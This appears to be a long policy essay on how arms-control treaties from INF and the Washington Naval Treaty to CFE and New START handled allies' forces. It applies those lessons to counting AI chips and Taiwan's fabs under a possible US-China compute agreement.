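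A better Western objection was that the talks dealt with land-based missiles. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in December 1982 that both sides had excluded submarine missiles (Hansard, 1982). Excluding them removes all the British missiles and 80 of the French ones, but not the 18 on land in France, which were intermediate-range ballistic missiles like the SS-20. If Moscow had accepted this exclusion and kept its demand for compensation, it could still have asked for 18 missiles in return.

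### What the "walk in the woods" let each side say

In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk near Geneva and worked out a package that neither government had approved. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s in Europe by two-thirds, to 75, and freeze those in Asia at about 90. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy 75 cruise missile launchers. Each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American launcher held four single-warhead missiles, so the package would have left 225 Soviet warheads and 300 American ones in Europe.

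The package's main attraction was that it did not mention Britain or France. Nitze could explain the 75 extra American warheads as making up for cruise missiles being slower than ballistic missiles and vulnerable to air defenses, which meant that Moscow had not been compensated for anything. Kvitsinsky could point out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, would have ballistic missiles of this range in Europe, and could call that advantage compensation for the British and French forces. Schroeder notes that Washington, London and Paris would all have rejected the Soviet explanation. But the package would not have required them to sign that explanation or Moscow to withdraw it.

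Washington told George Shultz, the secretary of state, to reject the package as "the Soviet Proposal", and Moscow rejected it in September. When the story reached the press, Soviet officials said the idea had been American and Washington had withdrawn it. Nitze had wanted a package that either government could disown, and both did. The episode shows that two experienced negotiators could write limits without settling the argument over allies. It is weaker evidence that their governments could have accepted those limits, since Nitze was acting without instructions and the American position was still the zero option.

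### From missiles to warheads

On December 21, 1982, the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which by his count was 162. The Soviet Union then had 243 SS-20s there. The United States would still deploy no missiles, and if Britain and France later reduced their forces, the Soviet Union would do the same. Lothar Ruehl, a senior official in the West German defense ministry, observed that the last SS-20 would then leave Europe only when Britain and France had given up all their strategic weapons. Time magazine doubted how much Andropov was giving up, because he had left open moving the surplus missiles east of the Urals, and trains could bring them back within a day.

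Western officials also objected that counting missiles favored the SS-20. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 162 of them carried 486, while the French missiles of the time carried one each. In May 1983 Andropov responded by offering equality in warheads as well as missiles, "with due account" for Britain and France, as Time's *Diplomacy* reported. Reagan called the change encouraging but still refused to count allied forces. Schroeder puts the British and French total at 434 warheads. At three warheads per missile, that equals about 145 SS-20s, 17 fewer than the 162 under a missile count.

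That total was open to dispute. Elsewhere Schroeder gives Britain 128 strategic warheads and France 98 on its missiles, 226 in all, which would have justified only 75 SS-20s. The larger figure probably rests on a higher Soviet estimate of how many warheads each British missile carried. So the change of unit, which sounded like a concession, depended on warhead counts known for certain only to the British and French governments, neither of which took part in the talks.

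A warhead count would also have helped Moscow later, because both allies were about to replace missiles that carried one or a few warheads with ones that carried many more. Schroeder expected France to have 592 submarine warheads by 1996, and Britain planned 512 for its Trident force, for a total of 1,104. At three warheads per SS-20, that would have entitled the Soviet Union to 368 missiles, one and a half times as many as it had in Europe in 1983. By September 1985, the Soviet count of British and French forces had already risen by 16 missiles and 96 warheads, to 178 missiles and 530 warheads. The increase exactly matches one new French submarine carrying 16 missiles with six warheads each. It would have entitled the Soviet Union to 16 more SS-20s under a missile count and 32 more under a warhead count.

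In August 1983 Andropov responded to the worry about the Urals by promising to destroy the 81 surplus SS-20s. Margaret Thatcher welcomed the idea in a letter to him from 10 Downing Street (1983) and asked how anyone would verify it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says that the Soviet side meant to destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher and could still have stockpiled spares. In October Andropov lowered his offer again, to about 140 SS-20s with 420 warheads. The United States then suggested a limit of 420 warheads for each side, and Moscow refused. Unlike Andropov's figure, the American limit was worldwide and would have covered the SS-20s in Asia.

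Each negotiator attributed the last proposal of 1983 to the other. According to Nitze, Kvitsinsky suggested in November that if Washington proposed an equal cut of 572 warheads on each side, Moscow would accept and leave British and French forces for later talks. Kvitsinsky said that Nitze had made the offer, and that Washington had been looking for a way to compensate Moscow "tacitly" without annoying its allies. The cut would have taken the United States from a planned 572 warheads to zero, while the Soviet Union kept whatever it had above 572. The Soviet delegation walked out on November 23, as the first American missiles were arriving.

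| Date | Soviet offer | SS-20s left in Europe | New American missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Match British and French missiles | 162 | None |
| May 1983 | Match British and French warheads | About 145 | None |
| August 1983 | Match missiles and destroy the surplus | 162 | None |
| October 1983 | Match a revised count of warheads | About 140 | None |
| November 1983 (disputed) | Equal cuts of 572 warheads | Those left after the cut | None |

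### The arguments in Moscow, Washington, London and Paris

Moscow wanted the British and French missiles counted, first of all because they were aimed at the Soviet Union. A planning staff at US Strategic Air Command headquarters assigned the British missiles their targets under NATO plans, and Britain would also fire them at the Soviet Union if it acted on its own authority. In April 1983 Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet foreign minister, described the British and French missiles as part of the alliance's common forces. If Moscow accepted equality with the United States alone, it would face an American force equal to its own plus 162 British and French missiles.

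Denis Healey, the Labour Party's foreign affairs spokesman, gave one of the best statements of this argument in the Commons the day after Andropov's first offer. He said that the planned British Trident force would have as much destructive power as all the SS-20s together. He asked how the government, which planned to spend £10 billion on Trident to influence Soviet policy, could expect the Soviet Union to ignore it. Pym answered that the talks concerned parity between the two superpowers and that counting British missiles distracted attention from the real imbalance. His answer explains why the British forces were outside the agenda but gives no reason for a Soviet planner to disregard them.

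Washington replied that it did not control the launch of British or French weapons and had no authority to bargain about them. Reagan repeated in October 1985 that the United States could not negotiate over other countries' missiles. This addressed only part of the Soviet demand. According to V. K. Sobakin, the Soviet writer on equal security, Moscow wanted to count the allied forces as an existing quantity without negotiating over them. Under this approach, London and Paris could have kept every missile while the United States accepted a lower limit than the Soviet Union's.

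If the treaty had counted French missiles, its balance would have depended on decisions in Paris. Each new French submarine would have raised the Soviet allowance, and Washington could neither have prevented the launch nor got anything in return for it. But the United States slightly overstated its lack of control, since it could put pressure on its allies even though it couldn't command them. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Shultz said afterwards that the British, French and Chinese would have to be persuaded to join in.

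The more persuasive Western argument was that British and French missiles did a different job from American ones, so Moscow was wrong to treat them as substitutes. Roy Dean, a former British Foreign Office official whom Schroeder quotes, said that Britain had never pretended that its deterrent could protect its allies. France promised nuclear retaliation for an attack on French soil but was vague about attacks on other countries. The SS-20s also threatened West Germany and Italy. If 162 British and French missiles had offset 162 SS-20s, those countries would have had no new American missiles and no British or French promise of protection in their place. French ministers had occasionally hinted at wider protection, which weakens the argument somewhat, but no West German government could have relied on those hints.

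Thatcher's letter to Andropov made the strongest version of the British case. It described the British force as a last resort, the minimum needed for deterrence and less than three percent of the size of the Soviet strategic missile and bomber force. A force already at the minimum can't be cut in proportion to another country's reductions. At most three of Britain's four submarines were likely to be at sea at once, and a much smaller force might have none on patrol when needed. Thatcher did not rule out ever counting British weapons, and said Britain would want to review its position if the superpowers reduced their strategic arsenals very substantially and Soviet defenses against missiles did not change significantly.

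France set similar conditions and also required progress on conventional and chemical weapons. French officials also had their own reason to refuse, since inclusion in a treaty between the blocs would have implied that French weapons defended more than France.

Thatcher and Andropov each chose the comparison that suited their argument. Thatcher compared strategic weapons, and by that measure her figure of three percent was fair. Andropov compared missiles in Europe, where Britain's 64 equaled about a quarter of the SS-20s and the British and French missiles together equaled two-thirds.

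### Whether Moscow mainly wanted to stop the American missiles

American officials believed the demand for compensation was a pretext. An internal paper from about March 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc* file, states that the basic Soviet aim was to stop the American deployment altogether, not just delay or shrink it. It cites Vadim Zagladin, a Soviet Communist Party official, who had told an Italian newspaper that month that 30 or 40 Pershings instead of 108 "would be the same for the USSR". *Time* quoted another Soviet official as saying that the Americans were not Europeans and had no business keeping nuclear weapons in Europe.

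The paper was an adversary's forecast, written to prepare a publicity campaign, but the offers of the next nine months fit it well. They raised and lowered the number of SS-20s and switched the unit from missiles to warheads and back, but they always set the number of new American missiles at zero. The November proposal is the best evidence because, if Nitze's account is right, Moscow was willing to postpone the question of British and French forces once it had a formula that kept the new American missiles out. NATO's consultative group on the talks concluded that concern about those forces had never been fundamental to the Soviet approach.

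The Soviet demand to count British and French forces was more than a way to keep American missiles out of Europe. Soviet negotiators had raised the issue since 1969, long before anyone planned to put Pershing IIs in Germany, and they kept raising it after the missiles had arrived. When the talks resumed in 1985, they made an informal offer that would have let the United States keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a time. The Soviet Union would have been allowed as many warheads there as the American cruise missiles and the British and French forces had combined. With 120 American warheads and 530 allied ones, that comes to 650, or about 217 SS-20s at three warheads each. If the demand had served only to keep American missiles out, it would have had little use in an offer that let some of them stay. The Soviet negotiators made clear, however, that they still wanted the American missiles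 removed eventually.

The charge that Moscow wanted to split NATO is harder to test, because a sincere demand for compensation would also have divided the alliance. The demand set governments that owned nuclear weapons against governments that wanted American protection, and it gave opponents of deployment in every NATO country a reasonable-sounding alternative. Schroeder, a US Navy lieutenant when she wrote the thesis, thought dividing NATO was one of Moscow's main purposes and limiting the British and French forces was a real but secondary one. Her ranking seems right for 1983, when the deployment date was close. After that, the British and French forces grew, the American missiles were already in place, and compensation had more to do with the military balance than with the protests.

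### Gorbachev drops the demand

Moscow gave up its demand for compensation for British and French missiles in steps. In Paris in October 1985, Gorbachev offered Britain and France direct talks and said that France's refusal to let others discuss its weapons "stands to reason". In January 1986 he proposed removing all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. For the first time, Moscow did not ask to keep SS-20s there to match British and French missiles. But it asked Britain and France to promise not to build up their forces, and the United States to stop supplying missiles to other countries, which would have ended the Trident sale. In May, Soviet negotiators said they would not ratify a treaty without a formal British and French commitment. By late September, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they had dropped their demands for the freeze and the restrictions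 on strategic missiles.

At Reykjavik the two leaders agreed in principle on no INF missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, and Gorbachev left out British and French forces. The summit collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defenses. Schroeder reports that Soviet spokesmen then brought back the old conditions, including the one on allied forces, but the American agency's summary of the proposals that Soviet negotiators presented in Geneva that November contains no such condition. On February 28, 1987, Gorbachev agreed to an INF treaty separate from SDI and strategic weapons. Two days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, confirmed that the treaty would not take British and French weapons into account. He added that Britain and France would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

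Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in a chapter of the volume by Gassert and colleagues, attribute the February decision mainly to SDI and the American political calendar. Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that the American defenses were unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum of February 25 that Gorbachev needed an INF agreement soon if he hoped to sign a larger treaty before Reagan left office. The Politburo approved the next day. This explains why Gorbachev separated INF from the other talks, but not fully why he could concede the point on British and French missiles, as he had already done at Reykjavik.

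The zero limit had changed what compensation would mean. With S, U and A again standing for Soviet, American and allied forces, Moscow's demand was for

S = U + A

Andropov's first offer would have let the Soviet Union keep 162 missiles, to match the British and French total, and the United States none. Reagan's zero option allowed neither country any, which left no allowance for the British and French missiles. Under a high ceiling, Moscow could have asked for a somewhat larger allowance than Washington's to offset them. To offset them under a ban, it had to keep an entire class of weapon that the Americans were giving up, or get London and Paris to accept limits of their own. Gorbachev sought such limits in the first half of 1986, but neither government would agree to them.

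Dropping the allowance for British and French missiles was also a smaller concession than it had seemed in 1983. Soviet long-range missiles could still hit Britain and France, and the treaty removed only three or four percent of the world's nuclear weapons. In exchange, the United States gave up its Pershing IIs, which Moscow feared much more than Polaris. Akhromeyev had also kept the claim open for the talks on strategic weapons. A compute ratio has no equivalent of the zero option, because neither the United States nor China is likely to give up AI chips altogether, and under any limit above zero they could still argue about whether to count allies' compute.

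### West Germany's Pershing 1As

A different kind of allied missile, West Germany's Pershing 1A, nearly held up the treaty in the last months of the talks. The West German air force had 72 of these older missiles, which had a range of about 750 kilometers. The missiles and launchers were German, but the nuclear warheads were American and stayed in American custody, so neither country could have used the weapons without the other.

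The German Pershing 1As were outside the talks while the proposed ban started at 1,000 kilometers. In 1987 the negotiators moved toward a second ban, on missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers, and in late April the Soviet side asked for the first time to include the American warheads for the Pershing 1As. The United States refused at once, saying that a treaty between two countries could not cover an ally's missiles or interfere with an existing program of cooperation.

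Eduard Shevardnadze, Gromyko's successor as foreign minister, complained to a West German delegation in July that Moscow couldn't find anyone to negotiate with. The Americans said the missiles were German. The Germans said the warheads were American and Bonn was not a party to the talks. He had a point, because both answers were accurate and together they left the complete weapon outside any commitment either government would make. The same division of control could arise with jointly controlled data centers.

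Washington was also concerned about its other allies, because accepting limits on one ally's weapons would make it harder to refuse limits on another's. Members of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democratic party warned that Moscow would turn to the British and French forces once the Pershing 1As were gone, and Thatcher objected for the same reason. The missiles also mattered to West Germany because its share in NATO's nuclear arsenal depended mainly on them and on the Tornado aircraft. But the Pershing 1As were obsolete and due to reach the end of their life in the early 1990s, and replacing them would have caused another public fight. Kohl's coalition partners, the Free Democrats, did not want Germany to be the last obstacle to a disarmament treaty.

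Tim Geiger's chapter in Gassert and colleagues describes how the solution came about. On August 18, 1987, Kvitsinsky, by then the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, visited the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who was on holiday in the south of France. He warned Genscher that the treaty was in danger and passed on a confidential suggestion from Shevardnadze that Bonn take the initiative. Genscher persuaded Chancellor Kohl, who announced on August 26 that West Germany would dismantle its Pershing 1As if the superpowers carried out their treaty. Kohl had not consulted NATO or his party's Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union, which accused him of breaking a promise and withdrew its ministers from the cabinet for some weeks.

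The negotiators still had to deal with the American part of the weapon. In September they agreed that once Bonn had ended the program of cooperation by its own decision, the United States would take back its reentry vehicles, the nose sections that carry a warhead to its target. It would remove the nuclear devices and guidance parts, which it could keep, and destroy the rest by the same procedures it used for reentry vehicles from its own missiles. The superpowers would eliminate all their own intermediate-range missiles no later than 15 days before the end of a three-year period, and the United States would use the last 15 days to destroy the reentry vehicles released by Germany. Washington stated that the arrangement did not apply to third countries' forces or affect its other programs with allies.

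Kohl's declaration got Moscow the destruction of the German missiles and let Washington keep its principle that a bilateral treaty does not limit an ally. Work on destroying the missiles began in April 1990 and finished in the fall of 1991. The declaration was possible because the missiles were old, West Germany depended on American warheads for them, and its government wanted the treaty. Britain and France met none of these conditions in full. Both were buying or building new missiles, and neither would have made a similar announcement to save a treaty between two other countries.

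### Russia's demand after New START

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. Russia has continued to make the claim that Akhromeyev had reserved for strategic weapons, that British and French forces should be counted. New START, the 2010 treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, did not count them. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia needed to know how to take the British and French arsenals into account before it returned to the subject.

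In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not depend on Britain or France, so Moscow was still willing to set aside its claim about their forces for a short, simple arrangement, as it had been in the 1970s and in 1987. The United States and Russia made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. President Trump called for a new and better treaty, and his administration wanted China in future talks. Russian diplomats said any wider negotiation would have to include Britain and France, neither of which had agreed to take part when New START expired.

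British and French warheads now make more difference to the US-Russian ratio than they did in Andropov's time. By common estimates, Britain had about 225 warheads in 2025 and France about 290. Together that is about a third of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side, although the limit covered only deployed weapons and the estimates include some in storage. Thatcher told Andropov that Britain would reconsider its position if the superpowers cut their strategic arsenals very substantially. They have since made such cuts, and a Russian negotiator could reasonably ask Britain whether its condition has been met.

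## Treaties that did count partners: Washington 1922 and conventional forces in Europe

Two treaties put partners' forces under a shared limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the whole British Empire one allowance of battleships, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, equal numbers of tanks. The partners signed both treaties themselves, whereas Britain and France never signed SALT or INF, and Soviet negotiators never got their missiles included in a US-Soviet count.

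### One allowance for the British Empire

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships while carrying heavy war debts. Together with France and Italy, they agreed in February 1922 to abandon most of this construction and limit the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits, including separate ones for aircraft carriers:

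| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Capital ship ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The ratio described the fleets' eventual relative sizes. At first the British Empire could keep 22 capital ships totaling 580,450 tons, the United States 18 totaling 500,650 and Japan 10 totaling 301,320. Under a replacement schedule running to 1942, the British and Americans would end with 15 ships each and Japan with 9, none larger than 35,000 tons. The parties also had to define tonnage, and they chose the weight of a ship fully equipped for war but without its fuel, though existing ships kept their old national ratings.

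Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had a delegate who signed for them, but the treaty set a single limit for the British Empire and none for its individual members. But it did name the ships to be scrapped. The British ships to be scrapped immediately included HMS New Zealand, which New Zealand had paid for and given to the Royal Navy, and HMAS Australia, the flagship of Australia's own navy.

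The Australian navy scuttled its flagship off Sydney on April 12, 1924, after less than nine years in full commission. Semaphore's *A Loss More Symbolic Than Material?* (2004), a paper from the navy's Sea Power Centre, argues that the government could have kept the ship. Australia had paid for, crewed and controlled it, so Britain could not count it in the British quota without Australian consent. The paper also suggests that Australia could have reclassified the ship as a cruiser, because its 12-inch guns were by then too small for a modern battle line. That would have been hard to argue once Australia's delegate had signed a treaty naming the ship.

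If Australia had refused before signing, the Empire's total would have stayed the same and Britain would probably have had to give up another ship. But Australia had its own reasons to agree. War loans stood at 68% of national income, the ship took the largest share of the navy's budget and crews, and the navy had already put it in reserve to save money. The single allowance for the Empire was easier to apply because Australia could no longer comfortably afford the flagship it was losing.

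### Who builds a warship and who owns it

Shipyards in the treaty states also built warships for other navies. The treaty counted a ship toward the navy that owned it, so a battleship built in Scotland for Brazil would not have counted toward the British allowance. Four of the treaty's articles dealt with the risks this created.

Article XV applied the treaty's limits on size and guns to ships that a party's yards built for outsiders. A state that had not signed could therefore not order a battleship above 35,000 tons from a British yard, the same limit that applied to any new battleship Britain built or bought. Article XVI required the builder's government to tell the other parties promptly when a foreign contract was signed and when work on the hull began, and to give the ship's dimensions. Neither article limited how many ships an outsider could buy, but few outsiders could afford battleships,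 so this probably mattered little in 1922. A party that felt threatened by a change in circumstances could call a conference, but the treaty had no clause that let it raise its own limit.

Article XVII barred a party at war from taking over warships that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done this in August 1914, when it seized two battleships intended for the Ottoman Empire. It renamed them Agincourt and Erin, and both appear in the treaty's list of British ships to scrap. The parties evidently took this rule seriously, since it was one of only two articles that a party could not suspend during a war.

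Article XVIII of the Washington treaty prohibited the parties from giving, selling or otherwise transferring their warships to any foreign navy. Soviet negotiators later wanted a similar ban in SALT II and got only the vaguer non-circumvention clause. The Washington parties could accept a flat ban partly because it left their export trade alone, since their shipyards could still build new warships for foreign buyers.

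Under the Washington treaty, a state that built a warship for another country did not have to count it against its own allowance, but it had to respect the size limits and report the sale. A treaty can therefore count equipment against its owner's limit and still put duties on the state that makes it. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. Japan objected to its 3 to 5 ratio with Britain and the United States, not to how the treaty counted the dominions, and wanted equality with both countries.

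### Twenty thousand tanks for each alliance

The CFE treaty, which 22 states signed in Paris on November 19, 1990, limited the forces of two whole alliances. It covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, so American tanks in Texas and Soviet tanks in Siberia did not count. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) lists the members of two "groups of States Parties", the 16 NATO countries and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact. The two groups had equal limits on tanks (20,000 each), armored vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Britain and France, which had refused to have their nuclear missiles counted with American ones, agreed to be counted in the Western group.

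A group ceiling alone would have allowed the Soviet Union to hold nearly all of its group's tanks. The treaty therefore capped any one state at 13,300, about a third of the 40,000 tanks the two groups were allowed in total. In its letter submitting the treaty to President George Bush, published with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), the State Department acknowledged that in practice the cap would affect only the Soviet Union. Germany had the largest quota in the Western group, at 4,166.

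Each group then divided its 20,000 among its members. The American government's commentary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, explains why the treaty required this. If a group had gone over its ceiling, every member might have been liable and nobody could have said which one had caused the breach. With national quotas, each state answered only for its own tanks. The table compares the Warsaw Pact's quotas with the holdings its members declared in November 1990, which come from a history of the treaty's inspections on the site of the Federation of American Scientists:

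| State | Tanks declared | Quota | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 20,694 | 13,150 | 7,544 (36%) |
| Czechoslovakia | 3,035 | 1,435 | 1,600 (53%) |
| Romania | 2,851 | 1,375 | 1,476 (52%) |
| Poland | 2,850 | 1,730 | 1,120 (39%) |
| Bulgaria | 2,416 | 1,475 | 941 (39%) |
| Hungary | 1,345 | 835 | 510 (38%) |
| Total | 33,191 | 20,000 | 13,191 (40%) |

The Soviet Union had the smallest percentage cut, while its five allies together had to give up 45% of their tanks. This comparison overstates the allies' share of the effort. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles to storage east of the Urals, according to a US congressional document, the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*. Those weapons weren't counted because they were outside the area the treaty covered.

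Members could trade quotas only within their own group. If Poland wanted 100 more tanks, another state in the Eastern group had to lower its quota by 100. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990), which the six Warsaw Pact members signed in Budapest, would also have required Poland to get the consent of the other interested members, including the Soviet Union. NATO's quotas totaled 19,142 tanks, leaving 858 unassigned.

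Every tank in the treaty area counted, whichever branch of a state's forces held it, unless an exception applied, such as for tanks still in the factory or awaiting export. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union claimed that tanks in its naval infantry and coastal defense units were exempt, and the other 21 states rejected this. According to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, the dispute held up ratification for months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to keep its total, including the tanks in those units, within the limits.

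### How the two groups came apart

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. When the treaty entered into force in November 1992, it balanced NATO against an alliance that no longer existed. The negotiators had foreseen that a state might leave its group or join the other one, but they provided only for an emergency conference of up to three weeks and wrote no rule for that state's quota.

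In May 1992, the successor states divided the Soviet quota among themselves in an agreement signed at Tashkent (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). Eight former Soviet republics replaced the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia split in two, bringing the number of parties to 30. The three Baltic states stayed outside the treaty.

NATO's enlargement did more damage to the count. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in March 1999 but remained in the treaty's Eastern group. On the quotas of 1990, the original NATO members plus Poland and Hungary could have had

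19,142 + 1,730 + 835 = 21,707 tanks

That is above 20,000 even without the Czech share of Czechoslovakia's quota. Yet every state and both of the treaty's groups would have stayed within their limits.

Russia complained that enlargement could put NATO above the agreed limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this argument false because the limits applied to the treaty's Western group, not to NATO itself. That is correct as a reading of the text, but the equal ceilings were meant to balance two alliances. Once Poland joined NATO, a count that grouped its tanks with Russia's no longer measured that balance. The new members also had a grievance, because they still had to coordinate their limits with Russia, as the White House complained in *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999).

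The CFE Treaty suggests that a count by bloc needs a rule, agreed at the start, for states that change sides. The national quotas kept working after 1991 because each belonged to one state, or to successor states that could divide it. The group ceilings had lost their purpose by 1999, though they were still legally valid.

### Counting by owner and by soil

The 30 parties tried to fix the treaty at Istanbul on November 19, 1999. Their *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Tractatenblad, 2001) deleted the definition of the two groups. Each state would instead have a national ceiling on the equipment it held anywhere in the area. A state with territory in the area would also have a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on its soil, whoever owned them.

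Suppose that Germany has 2,000 tanks at home and hosts 300 American ones. The American tanks count toward two ceilings, the national one of the United States and the territorial one of Germany:

German national total = 2,000

American national total = 300, plus any American tanks elsewhere in the area

German territorial total = 2,000 + 300 = 2,300

National ceilings alone would have let several allies mass their permitted tanks in one country on Russia's border, while territorial ceilings alone would have let a single state build up a very large force by spreading it across many hosts. Aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings. The original treaty had not given them regional limits either because, according to the American commentary, they move too easily for such limits to be practical.

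Under the agreement, tanks in transit did not count toward a country's territorial ceiling if they left within 21 days, and neither did tanks on a peace operation authorized by the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Other foreign forces needed the host's explicit consent in advance. A state could still raise its national ceiling if another party lowered its own by the same amount, but the two no longer had to belong to the same group. To prevent sudden shifts, no state could raise its tank ceiling by more than 150 in five years unless all the others agreed.

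This version never entered into force. All 30 parties had to ratify it, and NATO members would do so only if Russia kept the promises it made at Istanbul to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia*, Russia agreed to have no more than 153 tanks in Georgia by the end of 2000 and to close some of its bases there. Russia ratified the new version in 2004 and argued that it had done everything required of it. NATO governments disagreed, mainly because Russian troops remained in Moldova and at a base in Georgia. The new ceilings could not settle whether Russian forces should be in those countries at all, which was the subject of the dispute.

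The deadlock also left Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania out of the count. They joined NATO in 2004, but neither version of the treaty limited the forces on their soil. Russia objected to this gap on its border, but the three states could join the adapted treaty only once it was in force, and NATO members were withholding the ratifications it needed.

Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. The United States and its NATO allies then announced that they would suspend theirs. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, still lists no date of entry into force for the 1999 *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

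## Taiwan's chip factories

Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan. Like the shipyards under the Washington naval treaty, they make equipment that may count toward another country's total. American companies buy most of the AI chips made there, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Negotiators could count installed chips without addressing any of this, but the totals would not reliably indicate how many each side might have three years later.

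### From design to data center

Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon disks called wafers, using machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Each wafer yields many small pieces called dies. An AI die needs very fast memory beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of the market for that memory, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, and the American company Micron has the rest. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one unit. Server makers build the finished chips into racks, mostly for American cloud and AI companies.

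Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips. That share has probably slipped a little as TSMC has expanded in Arizona. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that when President Trump took office, American factories made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used. He said the share was heading for 40% and then 50% (The Independent, *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking*, 2026).

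Only the first Arizona fab is producing chips so far. TSMC expected the fab's output to rise by 80% in 2026, Taipei Times (2026) reported in April, and the City of Phoenix describes its yields, the proportion of usable chips, as comparable to those in Taiwan. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but these go into products such as phones and watches, so they don't add to a count of AI compute. Nvidia and AMD are also TSMC customers in Arizona, according to the Associated Press's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026).

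The table combines GeekRadar's production dates with the equipment dates in Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The process names refer to generations of manufacturing technology, from N4 (the oldest) to A16 (the newest).

| Arizona fab | Process | Equipment arrives | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Already in place | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
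| Third | N2 and A16 | September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth | Not confirmed by TSMC | No date | No date |

TSMC's Arizona fab does not yet give the United States a complete supply chain of its own. Until TSMC opens its first Arizona packaging plant, AI dies made in Phoenix that need its advanced packaging must go abroad, mostly to Taiwan. TSMC started early work on that plant only in 2026.

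### Counting the same chip twice

A chip factory makes chips used to train models elsewhere. Any treaty that counts data centers will count those chips when they arrive, so also crediting the factory's output to one side would count them twice.

Suppose that American data centers hold 10 million H100-equivalents and Chinese ones 2 million. Over a year Taiwan's fabs make 3 million more. Two million go to the United States, 500,000 to China under American export licenses and 500,000 to Japan. Neither side retires any chips or gets them from elsewhere. The table shows the totals at the end of the year, in millions, with and without a credit to the United States for Taiwan's output:

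| | Installed chips | Installed chips plus Taiwan's output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 15 |
| China | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 15 | 18 |
| US-China ratio | 4.8:1 | 6:1 |

The three countries have 15 million chips between them, but the second column adds up to 18 million. The American total includes 2 million chips twice. It also includes the 500,000 that went to China, so the treaty would count those chips for both rivals.

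The credit also adds yearly output to an existing stock, so negotiators would have to choose how many years to count. Counting one year adds 3 million to the American total and counting three adds 9 million, and nothing about the fab itself is a reason to prefer either.

However, a count of installed chips would miss any that a company bought and left in a Taiwanese warehouse. The CFE Treaty exempted tanks still in the factory or awaiting export. A compute treaty with a similar exemption for chips would need a time limit, perhaps a few months from the date of packaging.

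### How fast each side could rebuild

Fabs matter to a ratio mainly because agreements can end. If a compute treaty collapsed, each side's stock would grow as fast as it could get new chips. For example, if the treaty had held both sides at 5 million chips, and the United States could then get 3 million a year and China 500,000, they would have 11 million and 6 million after two years. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask about fabs before accepting equal stocks, and an American one to avoid the subject.

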